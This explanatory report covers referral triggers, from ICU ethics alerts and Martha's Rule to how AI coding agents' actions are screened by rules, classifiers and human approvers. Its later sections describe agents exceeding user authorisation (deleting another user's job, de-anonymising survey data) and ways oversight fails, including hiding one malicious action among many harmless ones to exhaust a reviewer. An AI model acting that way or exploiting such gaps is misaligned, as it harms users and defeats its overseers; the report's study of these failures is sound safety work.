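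Some evidence supports that definition. In an earlier study of 68 intensive care units, patients who met it had only a 7% chance of being at home with a good quality of life a year later.

The alert was part of a trial of coaching. It notified the coaches and the doctor in charge that the team was worried about a patient. Psychologists spent four months with the doctors in each of ten departments, observing team meetings and holding individual sessions on how to lead a team through ethical decisions. All the departments got the coaching, but in random order, so those still waiting served as controls (a stepped-wedge design). The main outcomes were written orders not to intubate or resuscitate, and staff ratings of the ethical climate.

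The trial needed 605 flagged patients, but clinicians flagged only 125 of 7,254, or 1.7%, when the researchers had expected about 10%. After exclusions, 83 remained for the main analysis. In the coached group, 29.7% of these patients received a written order, compared with 19.6% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and illness, the difference could easily be due to chance because there were so few patients. After seeing the shortfall, the researchers added an analysis of all 6,614 eligible patients. In that analysis, 3.4% of the coached group received a written order, compared with 1.9% of the control group, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall rating of the ethical climate didn't change.

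For anyone designing a trigger, the low number of patients flagged in the trial is more informative than the effect of the coaching. Clinicians in a 2019 pilot had identified ten times as many. The pilot included repeat admissions, which the trial left out. In the pilot, a researcher also went round asking staff about their patients, whereas staff in the trial had to open the record and place the alert themselves. Afterwards, the researchers asked the staff why they had flagged so few patients.

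| Reason | Doctors | Nurses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention to the study faded | 53.7% | 74.7% |
| The alert was hard to find in the record | 34.3% | 50.7% |
| Fear of blaming doctors | 28.4% | 44.2% |
| Doubt that it would change anything for the patient | 14.9% | 42.9% |
| Team meetings about the end of life had become more common | 35.8% | 35.0% |

None of these reasons involves failing to see the problem. Hierarchy discouraged nurses from using the alert even though it was anonymous, just as it discourages them from requesting ethics consultations. Nearly a quarter of the nurses worried that the alert wasn't anonymous enough, but 94.5% wanted to keep it.

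The coaching sessions suggest that the alert missed many patients. Of the 248 individual sessions, 40 were about patients the team had flagged, and 102 were about unflagged patients then in hospital whose treatment the doctor thought might be excessive. One doctor's concern doesn't meet the two-person definition, and several sessions may have covered the same patient. Still, when a coach asked about their patients, doctors raised unflagged ones about two and a half times as often as flagged ones.

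A rough estimate of sensitivity supports this. About 975 of the 6,614 patients died within a year, and clinicians had flagged about 70 of them. Most of the others may have had appropriate care, but Benoit and colleagues cite a review estimating that 33–38% of patients near the end of life receive non-beneficial treatment. If a third of the patients who died received such treatment, the staff flagged at most about a fifth of those cases. The true share could be higher, because many of the patients died months after the hospital stay and their non-beneficial treatment may have begun only after they left.

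The flags look fairly accurate, since about 84% of flagged patients died within a year, compared with about 15% of all patients. A patient's death doesn't prove that the treatment was excessive, but staff were clearly not flagging patients at random.

### Which patients would nurses refer?

If nurses see problems that they don't report, their views could also help choose the conditions for an automatic trigger. For *Triggers of intensive care patients with palliative care needs from nurses' perspective*, Schallenburger, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) held six focus groups with 28 intensive care nurses at four German university hospitals. They were studying when to call specialist palliative care, but they acknowledge that much of what the nurses described could equally belong in an ethics consultation.

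The nurses' triggers concerned the patient's prognosis, the patient's characteristics, the relatives, and cooperation between professions. Some were the usual recorded facts, such as certain cancers or a long stay. But nurses also wanted help with situations that can't be read from a chart, such as when doctors weren't open with relatives about the prognosis, when relatives demanded treatment the nurses thought hopeless, or when doctors continued life support for patients the nurses already regarded as dying.

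The researchers turned these into a questionnaire with 32 possible triggers and tried it on 23 nurses. At least half the nurses agreed with each of 30 triggers. A hospital that used all 30 would probably refer almost everyone in intensive care, so the list needs cutting before use. Among nurses who gave a number, the median threshold for referral was 14 days in intensive care or 21 days on a ventilator, much longer than the five days and 96 hours in the American studies.

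Nurses were also more inclined to refer younger patients, whereas published triggers tend to use old age as a criterion. Schallenburger and colleagues suggest that caring for a dying young person is harder on staff. A trigger based on concern may therefore partly measure how upset staff are, and it could miss an 85-year-old whose treatment troubles nobody.

Eight of the nurses' triggers had also appeared in an earlier survey of German intensive care doctors. Both professions accepted four: a request from the patient, a request from relatives, an incurable disease, and a high burden of symptoms. These four would be the easiest to introduce, but agreement between doctors and nurses is a poor guide to which triggers identify missed cases. Triggers about poor communication by doctors might identify more missed cases, but doctors are less likely to accept them. The focus group participants were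 volunteers, who may have been unusually keen on palliative care. Nobody has tested whether the 30 triggers identify the right patients.

### Calling for help when a patient is deteriorating

Hospitals have much better figures on the similar problem of getting urgent help to a patient who is getting worse. It is also easier to establish whether a patient needed intensive care than whether a case needed an ethicist.

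The MERIT trial (Hillman and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2005) tested a trigger based largely on checkable facts. Twelve Australian hospitals introduced an emergency team that staff were to call when a patient met set criteria, such as an abnormal heart rate, and 11 others carried on as before. Calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the control hospitals. But among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly, staff had called the team for only 30%. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was about the same in both groups. Using facts instead of judgement as the trigger didn't solve the problem, because a person still had to decide to call.

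England has since given that decision to more people. Under Martha's Rule, prompted by the death of Martha Mills, patients, families and staff can request a rapid review from a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Staff are also supposed to ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026.

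| Caller | Calls | Related to acute deterioration | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Staff calls about deterioration were right twice as often as family calls, but families found more than twice as many of the deteriorating patients. A hospital that took calls only from staff would have a higher positive predictive value but would miss most of these patients. Of the 4,336 deterioration calls, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment.

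Some of the other two-thirds of calls were still needed. More than a third of them raised another clinical concern, such as delayed medication or tests, and about as many were about communication. There were also few calls overall, with 1,180 in March 2026 in a country with about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, although not every ward had introduced the scheme.

Hospitals also use a fact-based trigger, an early warning score that combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Staff seek help when the score is high. From June 2025, hospitals recorded whether the last score before a Martha's Rule call was high enough to trigger a request for help. For 1,816 of 2,255 deterioration calls (81%), it was not. Yet 1,248 of those 1,816 patients were then transferred or had their treatment changed.

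The figures show that worried people found more than a thousand patients who needed a change in care and whose last score had raised no alarm. They don't show that the score misses 81% of deteriorating patients. When the score works, a team usually comes and nobody needs to invoke Martha's Rule, so the calls are disproportionately about patients whom the score missed. NHS England warns against using the data to compare the two methods.

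The data also don't show how many deteriorating patients nobody called about. A patient who is confused and has no visitors depends entirely on the staff. NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) announced a national evaluation of outcomes and staffing. Without waiting for it, the Department of Health and Social Care extended the scheme to all maternity services in June (*Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026). Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that every emergency department will have it by March 2028.

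The daily question to patients may be the part most worth copying in ethics. It prompted 448 of the deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026, and 80% of those led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Staff in Ghent also named far more patients when a researcher came and asked than when they had to raise the alert themselves. An ethics service could ask nurses and families a similar question every week, much as the Japanese ethics team does with staff on its monthly rounds.

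## How many cases should be referred when reviewers are scarce?

An ethicist who spends an afternoon with one family isn't available to another. Whether a case is worth reviewing depends on how likely the review is to prevent a bad decision, how bad that decision would be, and how much time and other resources the review would take.

### A threshold for referral

Let p be the chance that review would prevent a wrong decision, L the loss that this would avert, and c the cost of the review, measured in the same units as L. Skipping the review means an expected loss of p × L. Holding it costs c, whatever the reviewers find. So the institution should refer the case when

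p × L > c, which is the same as p > c / L.

If L is 50 times c, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. A case with a 3% chance of being changed by review should therefore be referred, even though 97 of every 100 such reviews would change nothing.

Pauker and Kassirer published a similar rule in 1975 for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For reviews, H is c, the burden of a review, and B is L − c, the loss a useful review averts minus that burden, so the formula reduces to c / L. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the same idea to referring a patient to a higher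 level of care.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the values a threshold implies. Treating at a 5% risk implies that an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out. A hospital that calls an ethicist only when the chance of preventing a wrong decision is at least 20% acts as if a wrong decision about life support were only five times as bad as the burden of a consultation.

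In the invented hospital with 1,000 cases, 17% of the 230 referred cases needed review, compared with 1.3% of the 770 others. Suppose review corrects every case that needs it. At a 2% threshold, the hospital should review only the referred cases. The trigger is useful only when L is between about six and 77 times c. Below that range, no case is worth reviewing, and above it, all 1,000 are.

### What the formula leaves out

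People disagree about L for ethical reasons. The doctors of the man on the ventilator may think the worst mistake is weeks of pointless suffering, while his daughter thinks it is letting him die when he wanted every chance. If one side puts L at 10 times c and the other at 500 times c, their thresholds are 10% and 0.2%.

Medicine has the same difficulty even when the losses are less contested. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, researchers haven't agreed on the best way to set a treatment threshold, which varies with the weight that clinicians and patients give to risks and benefits. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a multiplier for those values, so someone who counts a treatment's harms double needs twice the probability before accepting it. A multiplier would make an ethical disagreement visible, but someone would still have to choose the number, and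 in a hospital the daughter is unlikely to be the one choosing.

Some people have a claim to a hearing even when it won't change the decision. If a Texas ethics committee were certain to agree with the doctor, p would be zero and the formula would rule out a meeting, yet the law still entitles the family to attend and argue. It would be better to set aside places for these cases first and use the formula for the rest. If a hospital instead added the value of a hearing to the formula, families could still lose their hearing when reviewers were busy.

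### When reviewers can take only 100 cases

Suppose the reviewers in the invented hospital have time for only 100 of the 230 referrals and pick them at random. They will see about 17 of the 40 referred cases that needed review (40 × 100 / 230). The trigger had already missed another ten, so the share of cases needing review that get it falls from 80% (40 of 50) to 35% (about 17 of 50), although the trigger is as accurate as before.

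When reviewers are scarce, taking one case means turning another away, so the threshold for referral rises until only 100 cases exceed it. Reviewers should choose the cases with the highest p × L, or the highest p × L per hour of review if some reviews take longer than others.

They could estimate p from something in the record. Suppose nurses have noted an open disagreement in 30 of the 40 referred cases that need review and 57 of the 190 that don't. The reviewers take those 87 first and fill the other 13 places at random.

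Or someone could briefly screen all 230 cases first. Suppose this person sends on for full review 90% of the cases that need it and 30% of the others, or 93 cases in all. The time spent screening leaves less time for full reviews.

| How the reviewers choose | Full reviews | Cases needing review that get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 100 | 17 of 50 |
| Recorded disagreement first | 100 | 31 of 50 |
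| First look that takes a tenth as long as a review | 77 | 30 of 50 |
| First look that takes a quarter as long | 42 | 16 of 50 |

Ranking and a first look can each nearly double the number, but a slow first look is no better than picking cases at random. Ranking also fails if the sign it uses is unrelated to need, as with the palliative care triggers at Duke. A first look by one person also faces Hunter's objection that one reader misses what another would notice. Neither method can find the ten cases that nobody referred.

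### Do reviewers get worse as cases pile up?

The table assumes that reviewers judge the hundredth case as well as the first. The usual evidence against this comes from drug-safety alerts, which appear when a doctor prescribes something that may be dangerous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a more recent study at one hospital, found that doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

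Overriding an alert can be the right decision, however. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and doctors who checked the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. A doctor may reasonably dismiss a warning about a drug the patient has taken safely for years. High override rates may therefore result from the alerts' low positive predictive value rather than from doctors' fatigue.

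*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports more direct evidence of inattention, with 55% of the physicians surveyed admitting that they dismissed alerts without reading them. The researchers then removed two types of alert, which together had appeared about 13,000 times a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. Those alerts had probably been taking up attention for very little benefit.

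*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why people stop responding to alerts: overload, when they can't sort the useful alerts from the useless ones, and desensitisation, when an alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar. The study analysed more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, that 112 primary care clinicians received over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled made no difference, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over time.

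These results fit overload better than desensitisation. They compare different clinicians, rather than the same clinician under different conditions, so other differences between clinicians could explain part of the pattern. But they suggest that an ethics service should worry more about how many referrals are useless or repeated than about the total number.

The evidence from radiology is contradictory. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms, and their specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no such decline in real screening, where 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts found cancer at the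 same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 women, while the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and specificity rose.

The English study deserves more weight because it is far larger and the readers knew that real patients depended on them. They also chose their own pace and breaks, which may be why they coped so well. But the drop in callbacks is a reason for caution, because Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers may simply have become more reluctant to raise an alarm. Any such reluctance did no measurable harm in England, where most alarms were false, but it could do harm on an ethics committee whose members had been raising good objections.

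### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe. Turan considers an AI agent that writes software and can delete files or publish code. A second program, the guard, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a cutoff go ahead, and the rest wait for a person to approve or reject them.

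Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. Turan had labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked. The penalty was 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for a needless referral. Referring almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, because the guard could not catch every dangerous action without also stopping nearly all the safe ones. Turan chose the 50:1 ratio and acknowledges that a lower one would give a different result.

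Turan also had an AI model label the actions while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. This suggests that the right label is often disputable, but it doesn't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

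The tired reviewer exists only in a simulation. If n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

1 − 0.02 × (n − C) once n exceeds C, but never less than 0.2.

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of referrals exceeds the reviewer's capacity, C. With a capacity of 25, the chance of catching a dangerous action is 60% at the 45th referral and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the guard's cutoff and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard didn't refer them or because the reviewer approved them.

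| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises with the share of actions referred, peaks and then falls, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U. An attacker could exploit the fall by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard referred most routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time.

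Turan acknowledges that the inverted U follows from the assumed reviewer and that nobody has fitted the formula to real people. If the reviewer tired more slowly, referring every case might work best. The simulated reviewer is also unrealistic in making no mistakes when fresh and never recovering from fatigue. Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated reviewers improve for a while before they decline.

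Under Turan's formula, extra cases do harm only when they come before more important ones. Suppose the invented hospital's reviewers have a capacity of 100 but keep going when they are tired. If they see all 1,000 cases in random order, they catch about 15 of the 50 that needed review. If they see only the 230 that the trigger refers, they catch about 25. If they see those 230 first and then the other 770, they catch about 27. A committee with a weekly list can put the important cases first, but someone approving an agent's actions one by one usually can't.

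Real approvers do seem to tire. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make AI agents, told a US government consultation that people who see many confirmation prompts start approving without scrutiny. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring this by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. An ethics committee could do the same by adding a mock application with a serious flaw to a long agenda.

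### Auditing the cases nobody referred

All these calculations depend on knowing how many cases the trigger misses, which a panel can estimate by reading a random sample of the unreferred files.

Suppose the panel reads 200 of the 770 and finds no missed case. If a share m of the unreferred cases needed review, the chance of this result is (1 − m)²⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 1.5%, so the 95% upper bound on m is about 1.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general formula for this bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for a sample of n. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a good approximation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of 3" for drug side effects that never appeared in a trial.

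A bound of 1.5% allows about 11 missed cases among the 770. The formula assumes a very large pool of files, but 200 is more than a quarter of 770, and an exact calculation gives nine. With 40 cases correctly referred and 11 missed, the trigger's sensitivity would be 78%, so an audit that finds no missed cases can't rule out a trigger that misses about a fifth of the cases it should refer. If the panel found three missed cases, the best estimate of the total would be about 12, but anything from 4 to about 30 would be plausible.

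The panel could learn more from the same number of files by reading a larger share of those most likely to contain a missed case, such as the files of patients who died without relatives. If it read half of those files and a tenth of the rest, it would count each missed case found in the first group as two and each in the second as ten to estimate the total.

Such audits are rare partly because they look wasteful under the referral rule. An hour spent on an unreferred file has a 1.3% chance of turning up a case that needed review, compared with 17% for an hour spent on the waiting list. The audit also usually comes too late to help the patient or research subject, so the benefit goes to later cases, if the institution improves its trigger.

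Universities made a similar objection when the US government considered audits of research. Under a proposal in the Federal Register (2011), investigators could have started low-risk studies as soon as they filed a form of about one page, and institutions would have audited a small share of the forms. The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of 188 research universities, replied in *Response to HHS and OSTP on Human Subjects Research Protections* (Blum, 2011) that registration and audits would "not add protections to current subjects" and would increase the burden on everyone else. The council is mostly right about current subjects, but it overlooks future ones. The rule the government adopted in 2017 doesn't require such audits.

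Some institutions also have no cases to sample. Brown University's *Human Subjects Research Self-Determination Tool* (2021) helps investigators decide whether a project counts as human-subjects research and tells them not to send the completed form to the review office, so the office may never learn that the project exists. UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) lets researchers exempt their own studies in four categories and states that the IRB will not review those studies.

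Hospitals do have records of their unreferred patients, but at half an hour per file, an audit of 200 would take each panel member 100 hours. That is too much for the median US hospital, which has three ethics consultations a year. Managers may also not want a written list of patients the hospital failed. An audit would be more practical if hospitals shared the work. Ten hospitals with the same trigger could read 60 files each, and if they found no missed cases, the upper bound on their average rate of missed cases would be about 0.5%.

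## How do AI systems decide what to refer to people, and how well does it work?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Its developers decide which actions it may take alone and which it must first refer to a person. In 2026 they rely on fixed rules, confidence thresholds, a second model that screens the agent's actions, and the agent's own judgement about when to ask. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, combine several of these methods. Most measurements of how well the methods work come from coding agents, whose developers worry mainly about deleted data and leaked passwords, so there is much better evidence on dangerous commands than on ethical problems.

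### An escalation rule, term by term

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a rule for when an agent should escalate, which means stopping to ask a person. The agent escalates if at least one of these conditions holds:

p < τ, or the action belongs to A, or cost > B.

Here p is the probability that the agent will succeed, τ is a confidence threshold, A is the set of irreversible actions, and B is the most the agent may spend without asking.

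| Term | Where it comes from | Fact or estimate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | The system | The system's estimate of its own chances |
| τ and B | People, in advance | Fixed numbers |
| Whether the action belongs to A | A list, or a judgement about what the action would do | A fact if the list names specific commands, otherwise an estimate |
| Cost | A price or a forecast | A fact for a purchase at a stated price, an estimate for an open-ended job |

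The third row is not entirely clear-cut. Software can easily recognise a command that deletes a file, but the deletion is reversible if a backup exists, and the agent may not know whether one does.

The rule has no term for harm to people. Suppose the sociologist who surveyed nurses about their mistakes gives the anonymous answers to an agent and asks for a table of mistakes by age group. Some ages are missing, so the agent fills them in by matching the answers to a staff roster in the same folder, which leaves the sociologist with a file that links nurses' names to their mistakes. The rule allows this because the matching costs almost nothing, is easy to undo and will probably work.

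Roitman also wants agents to escalate when a task falls outside its defined scope or conflicts with a safety rule. Either condition could trigger escalation in the roster case, but only if someone anticipated such a case or the agent realises that matching the files goes beyond the request.

### What the fixed rules cover

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions that need approval, including commands that require wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Software can check for all of these without knowing what the agent is trying to do.

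In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff give a typical breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and went ahead without approval. The other 720 would once have gone to a person for approval. Instead, a second agent reviewed them, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. In the other three cases, or 0.03% of all the actions, it stopped and asked the user.

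The sandbox works like an exemption category, because actions inside it skip review. The nurses' answers and the staff roster are in the same folder, so matching them would be one of the 9,280 actions. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of those were harmful, and they acknowledge that a model could misbehave inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it.

Users also weaken fixed rules that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its users had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run nearly any program it writes.

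### What a second model catches

Claude Code has a similar screening model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing files inside the project need no screening. Most other actions go through a quick check that errs towards blocking, and the classifier then reasons more carefully about anything the check flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A blocked agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

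Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real ones in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the unauthorised ones. Adding the careful check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In the terms used for hospital triggers, sensitivity fell from about 93% to 83%, while specificity rose from 91.5% to 99.6%.

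With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It therefore excludes harm that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. OpenAI's reviewer also has to estimate both risk and authorisation. The company's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them.

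How often a classifier misses risky actions depends heavily on how obvious the danger is. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which auto mode's classifier missed 81% of the risky actions in a set of 128 ambiguous scenarios.

| Screener | Test cases | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Invented attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions | 0.7% |
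| Anthropic's classifier | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Invented cases of overeager agents | 9.7% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic's classifier | Ambiguous scenarios reported by Machine Heart | 81% |
| Paid testers | The same 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 86% |

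The ethical cases people most need to see probably resemble the ambiguous scenarios more than the leaked passwords. For example, adding names to an anonymous survey doesn't look like an attack and may even look helpful.

### Are people any better at approving actions?

The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, including 800 that the testers approved. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier refused would have raised the total only to 943.

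The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose database might be deleted. Anthropic also published the result to justify making the classifier the default. Still, the gap is so large that more careful users would probably narrow it but not close it. Simon Willison, who writes about software, agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

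Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose between the two approaches themselves and their choice may have depended on the project.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that users read the plans, but not that they catch more harm in them, since a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. The sociologist might well object to a plan that included "match responses to staff roster", but approve the same step without thinking if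 it appeared as one command among 60.

Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that the screening model in the company's coding tool interrupted about 7% of chats at least once. Like OpenAI's figure of three in 10,000, this measures how much work the system leaves for people, but not whether it interrupts them at the right moments.

### How confident should an agent be before it acts alone?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold much like the one for ethical review in the previous section. If p is the chance that the agent's decision is right, w the cost of acting on a wrong decision, and h the cost of asking a human, the agent should ask when

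p < 1 − h / w.

If a mistake is four times as bad as interrupting a person to ask, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. Roitman suggests a threshold of 90% for a medical agent and 50% for one that summarises content. By this formula, those thresholds would be right if a medical mistake were ten times as bad as an interruption, and a bad summary twice as bad.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. They gave each model a simple predictive rule and told it the rule's accuracy. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or ask a human. The researchers used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would ask a human half the time.

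GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same company, but their thresholds were 53% and 91%. GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake were about twice as bad as asking, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100%, which suggests that they would usually ask even if their prediction were certain to be right. A model's size didn't predict its threshold. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how many cases reach its staff.

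The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it referred decisions to a person when it had no accuracy figure. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

Training fixed part of the problem. After practising on worked examples of the cost calculation, one model made almost perfect decisions, even on a kind of task it hadn't trained on, but only when someone supplied the accuracy figure. Otherwise it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. It then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when a mistake counted as four times as bad as asking. The models tested were mostly small or older, and today's best ones may estimate their accuracy better,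 but the formula can't help an agent that has no good estimate of p.

*LEASH* (2026) does not need an accurate probability because it ranks tasks by uncertainty and hands over a chosen share of them, though to a stronger agent rather than a person. One uncertain step is enough to hand over a task, so *LEASH* bases the threshold for individual steps on the highest score in each task. If the threshold instead gave each step an independent 1% chance of triggering a handover, about 40% of 50-step tasks would be handed over. A system like this keeps the workload predictable, but it will refer about the same number of tasks whether many or none are dangerous.

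### When a confident system should still ask

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a healthcare system that often asked for help when it was confident, whereas a confidence threshold triggers a request only when a system is uncertain. Its AI agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, and pass difficult cases up through three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence in that assessment, its reasoning, and whether it recommends escalation. One recommendation is enough to propose moving a case up, though the next tier can refuse it. The system can also ask for a human clinician.

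Agents were often more confident when they requested human review. When they asked for a clinician despite being more than 90% confident, they had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. An agent that is 95% confident a patient is in danger has good reason to refer the case, but a rule that refers cases only when confidence falls below 70% would miss it.

A threshold therefore has to be based on the chance that acting alone will turn out badly, which may be high even when the agent is sure of its assessment. Alternatively, designers can make risk a separate condition, so that a serious case goes to a person however confident the system is. Kim and colleagues' finding doesn't establish that the requests were justified, but people seemed to help. In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's accuracy at medical triage from 40% to 60%.

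Even a well-calibrated system can be confident for the wrong reason in an ethical dispute. The doctors treating the man on the ventilator may be certain, and correct, that he won't recover. But his daughter disagrees with them about whether he would want to continue anyway, and an accurate prognosis doesn't settle that.

### When the agent decides to stop

Agents also ask questions that no rule requires. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, where a turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it stops. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

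When Claude stopped itself, it was to get approval before acting only 11% of the time. More often, it stopped to have the user choose between approaches (35%) or to get test results or other diagnostic information (21%). Anthropic takes this pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The study did not measure how often Claude failed to ask when it should have.

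Anthropic's incident log gives examples of such failures. One user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer cluster. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Asking the user which job they meant would have prevented the problem, but the agent apparently didn't detect that it was guessing.

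Developers can give an AI agent written rules to consult. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent check a set of rules before every consequential action, and then proceed, change its plan or ask a person. They acknowledge that the same question can get different answers on different runs, because a language model's output is partly random. A rule that triggers an ethics review on a patient's fifth day in intensive care doesn't vary in this way.

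### Do models notice ethical problems without a prompt?

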